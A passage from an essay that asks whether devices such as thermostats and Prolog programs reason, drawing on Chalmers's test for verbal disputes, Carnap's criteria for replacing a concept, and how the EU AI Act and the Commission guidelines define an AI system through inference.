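They measure the gap against what the AI pioneer Allen Newell called a physical symbol system, a machine that stores structured symbols and works on them by rules. People come much closer than other animals to such a machine's ability to handle higher-order relations, which are relations between relations. Seeing that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, for example, means comparing two relations, whereas seeing that the bird is in its nest involves only one. Griffin's success with the four cups, ten years later, doesn't obviously count against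 this, because he could have succeeded by ruling out a cup.

*Darwin's mistake* argues for a discontinuity between human and animal minds, but its abstract locates that discontinuity in the "degree" to which animals approximate a symbol system. Penn and colleagues are therefore describing a large gap on a scale, which is compatible with the claim that reasoning comes in degrees. Their measure is also awkward for anyone who wants to deny that machines can reason, because a computer running Prolog is a physical symbol system and so may fall on the same side of the gap as people, with chimpanzees on the other. The nightlights and the thermostat fall far short because they store no structured symbols.

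Critics replied in the same issue of the journal. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), whose title refers to traits found in only one species, attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives. If they were alive, the scale might look continuous. The reply also calls it premature to reduce the difference to a single trait. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might show more relational thought if they first had the experiences that lead up to it in children. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan asks whether the gap comes from symbol systems outside the head, such as language.

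These replies concern where the gap came from and whether it could close. Even if extinct relatives once filled it, the gap still exists among living animals, and a line drawn through it would be useful because no living animal would be a borderline case. Machines are different because engineers can build whatever is missing from the series.

### Banning the word

Two people who agree on every fact about a device but disagree about whether it reasons may only be arguing about a word. Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish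 these two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they do, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal. The ban also covers undisputed synonyms, so anyone who bans "reason" should probably ban "infer", "conclude" and "think".

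The couple arguing over the nightlight may find that they have nothing left to say. They agree about the sensor, the gate and the lamp, and probably also that the nightlight feels nothing and can't change its mind. But Chalmers points out that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. With all those words banned, philosophers would still disagree about whether:

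- a thermostat's state could be wrong about the room if nobody had given the thermostat a job;
- someone who remembers last night's rain and comes to believe that the streets are wet must also regard the rain as evidence;
- enough gates, arranged in the right way, could do everything that goes on in a juror who weighs testimony.

These disagreements are mostly about people and about machines far larger than the nightlight, and none is about the nightlight itself.

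Chalmers has another method for questions of the form "What is X?", which is to give each side's meaning its own subscript. Let reasoning₁ be turning inputs into outputs by a logical rule, and let reasoning₂ be drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it. Both sides can then agree that the motion nightlight does the first and not the second. They can still disagree about whether reasoning₂ is just a lot of reasoning₁, suitably organised, and counting gates won't settle that question.

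The test has an exception. Some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express them, and banning the word for such a concept leaves people unable to state a real disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would stop people from stating their moral disagreements but wouldn't resolve them. Boghossian, who once suspected that nobody can analyse what following a rule is, might claim this exception for reasoning. But he also says a lot about reasoning in other terms, such as who is to blame for a mistake, so people should still have plenty to argue about without the word.

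### Choosing a better word

One answer to a verbal dispute can still be better than another. Chalmers quotes Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish even though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and a zoologist can agree on the facts about whales, but zoologists had good reasons for using the word "fish" their way.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap also discussed fish, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), as an example of replacing an everyday concept with a more scientific one. He set four conditions for a good replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take over most of its uses, and it should be exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. Finally, it should be as simple as the other conditions allow.

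The table compares a broad definition, on which any logical rule from inputs to outputs is enough, with Boghossian's Taking Condition.

| Carnap's condition | Broad definition | Taking Condition |
|---|---|---|
| similar | includes mousetraps and cisterns | fits adults well, toddlers and dogs less clearly |
| exact | only once somebody says which rules count | not without an account of what taking is |
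| fruitful | covers everything in the theory of circuits | connects reasoning with responsibility |
| simple | very | fairly |

Carnap allowed a replacement to differ a good deal from ordinary use if the gain was large enough. The broad side could therefore accept that a mousetrap reasons if this made a general theory possible, but that theory already exists. Mathematicians proved their theorems about gates and state machines using words like "function" and "circuit". Adding "reasoning" would not improve those theorems, and it would leave everyone else without a separate word for what jurors do.

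The Taking Condition reserves that word for jurors, but it helps little in doubtful cases, where people most need a definition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of rules built into a mind may meet Carnap's criteria better than either. It is exact enough for psychologists to test its predictions about which mental steps will fade with conditioning. It also excludes the nightlight, although nobody designed the account to do that.

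### Where European law draws a line

Chalmers notes that verbal questions can matter in law, where people's lives may depend on what counts as murder or marriage. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "infers" to draw such a line between AI and other software. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system must have some autonomy, and it may adapt after release but doesn't have to.

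Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems. It excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as two families of techniques that make inference possible.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the AI Act's definition of "AI system" unchanged, though it changed the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of smaller companies. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the old definition word for word. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the first step in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems is to check whether a system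 meets this definition.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give more detail. The Commission says that its understanding of inference doesn't contradict an international standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", so the legal question is close to the philosophical one. The guidelines mention neither thermostats nor Prolog, but their other examples suggest how both would be classified.

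| System | AI system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary thermostat | no | it applies a fixed rule that people chose |
| thermostat that adjusts its head start | probably not | it adapts, but only by a very simple calculation |
| spreadsheet or database search | no | the Commission calls this basic data processing |
| traditional chess program | no | it searches using rules that people wrote in advance |
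| medical expert system in Prolog | probably yes | it draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |

The nearest example to the adjusting thermostat is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, which the Commission excludes as too simple. Learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to count as AI, since an expert system that never learns can qualify and a thermostat that learns every morning probably doesn't.

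Expert systems are hard to classify because people wrote all their rules, which recital 12 seems to exclude. The Commission responds that such systems "learn from knowledge" and can apply it to new situations by matching and chaining. On this reading, the law distinguishes telling a machine what to do from giving it information to work with. That is roughly the difference between the Prolog program that stores a reply for each coloured thing and the one that stores facts about colours, so two programs could print the same answers and still be classified differently.

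This distinction is hard to apply consistently. One of the Commission's examples of basic data processing is a search for all customers who bought a certain product in the last month. A programmer could write that search as a Prolog query, and Prolog would run it with the same matching and backtracking that it uses for a diagnosis. The Commission lists searching among the operations by which AI systems "reason", but puts a chess program that searches for good moves outside the definition. It gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

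Some systems fall outside the definition of an AI system even though the Commission says they can infer. It excludes certain methods for speeding up mathematical optimisation because they do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects that this contradicts recital 12, and that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. The objection is right about inference, since a proof that Jevons's logic piano could handle in 1869 is still deductive today.

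The Commission can reply that it is regulating products, not explaining reasoning. It tells readers not to apply the definition mechanically, and adds that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A rough line can work well enough for regulating products. But if the purpose of regulating them is to protect people, a system's decisions may matter more than how it reaches them, since a person refused a loan by a program is no better off if the program never inferred anything.
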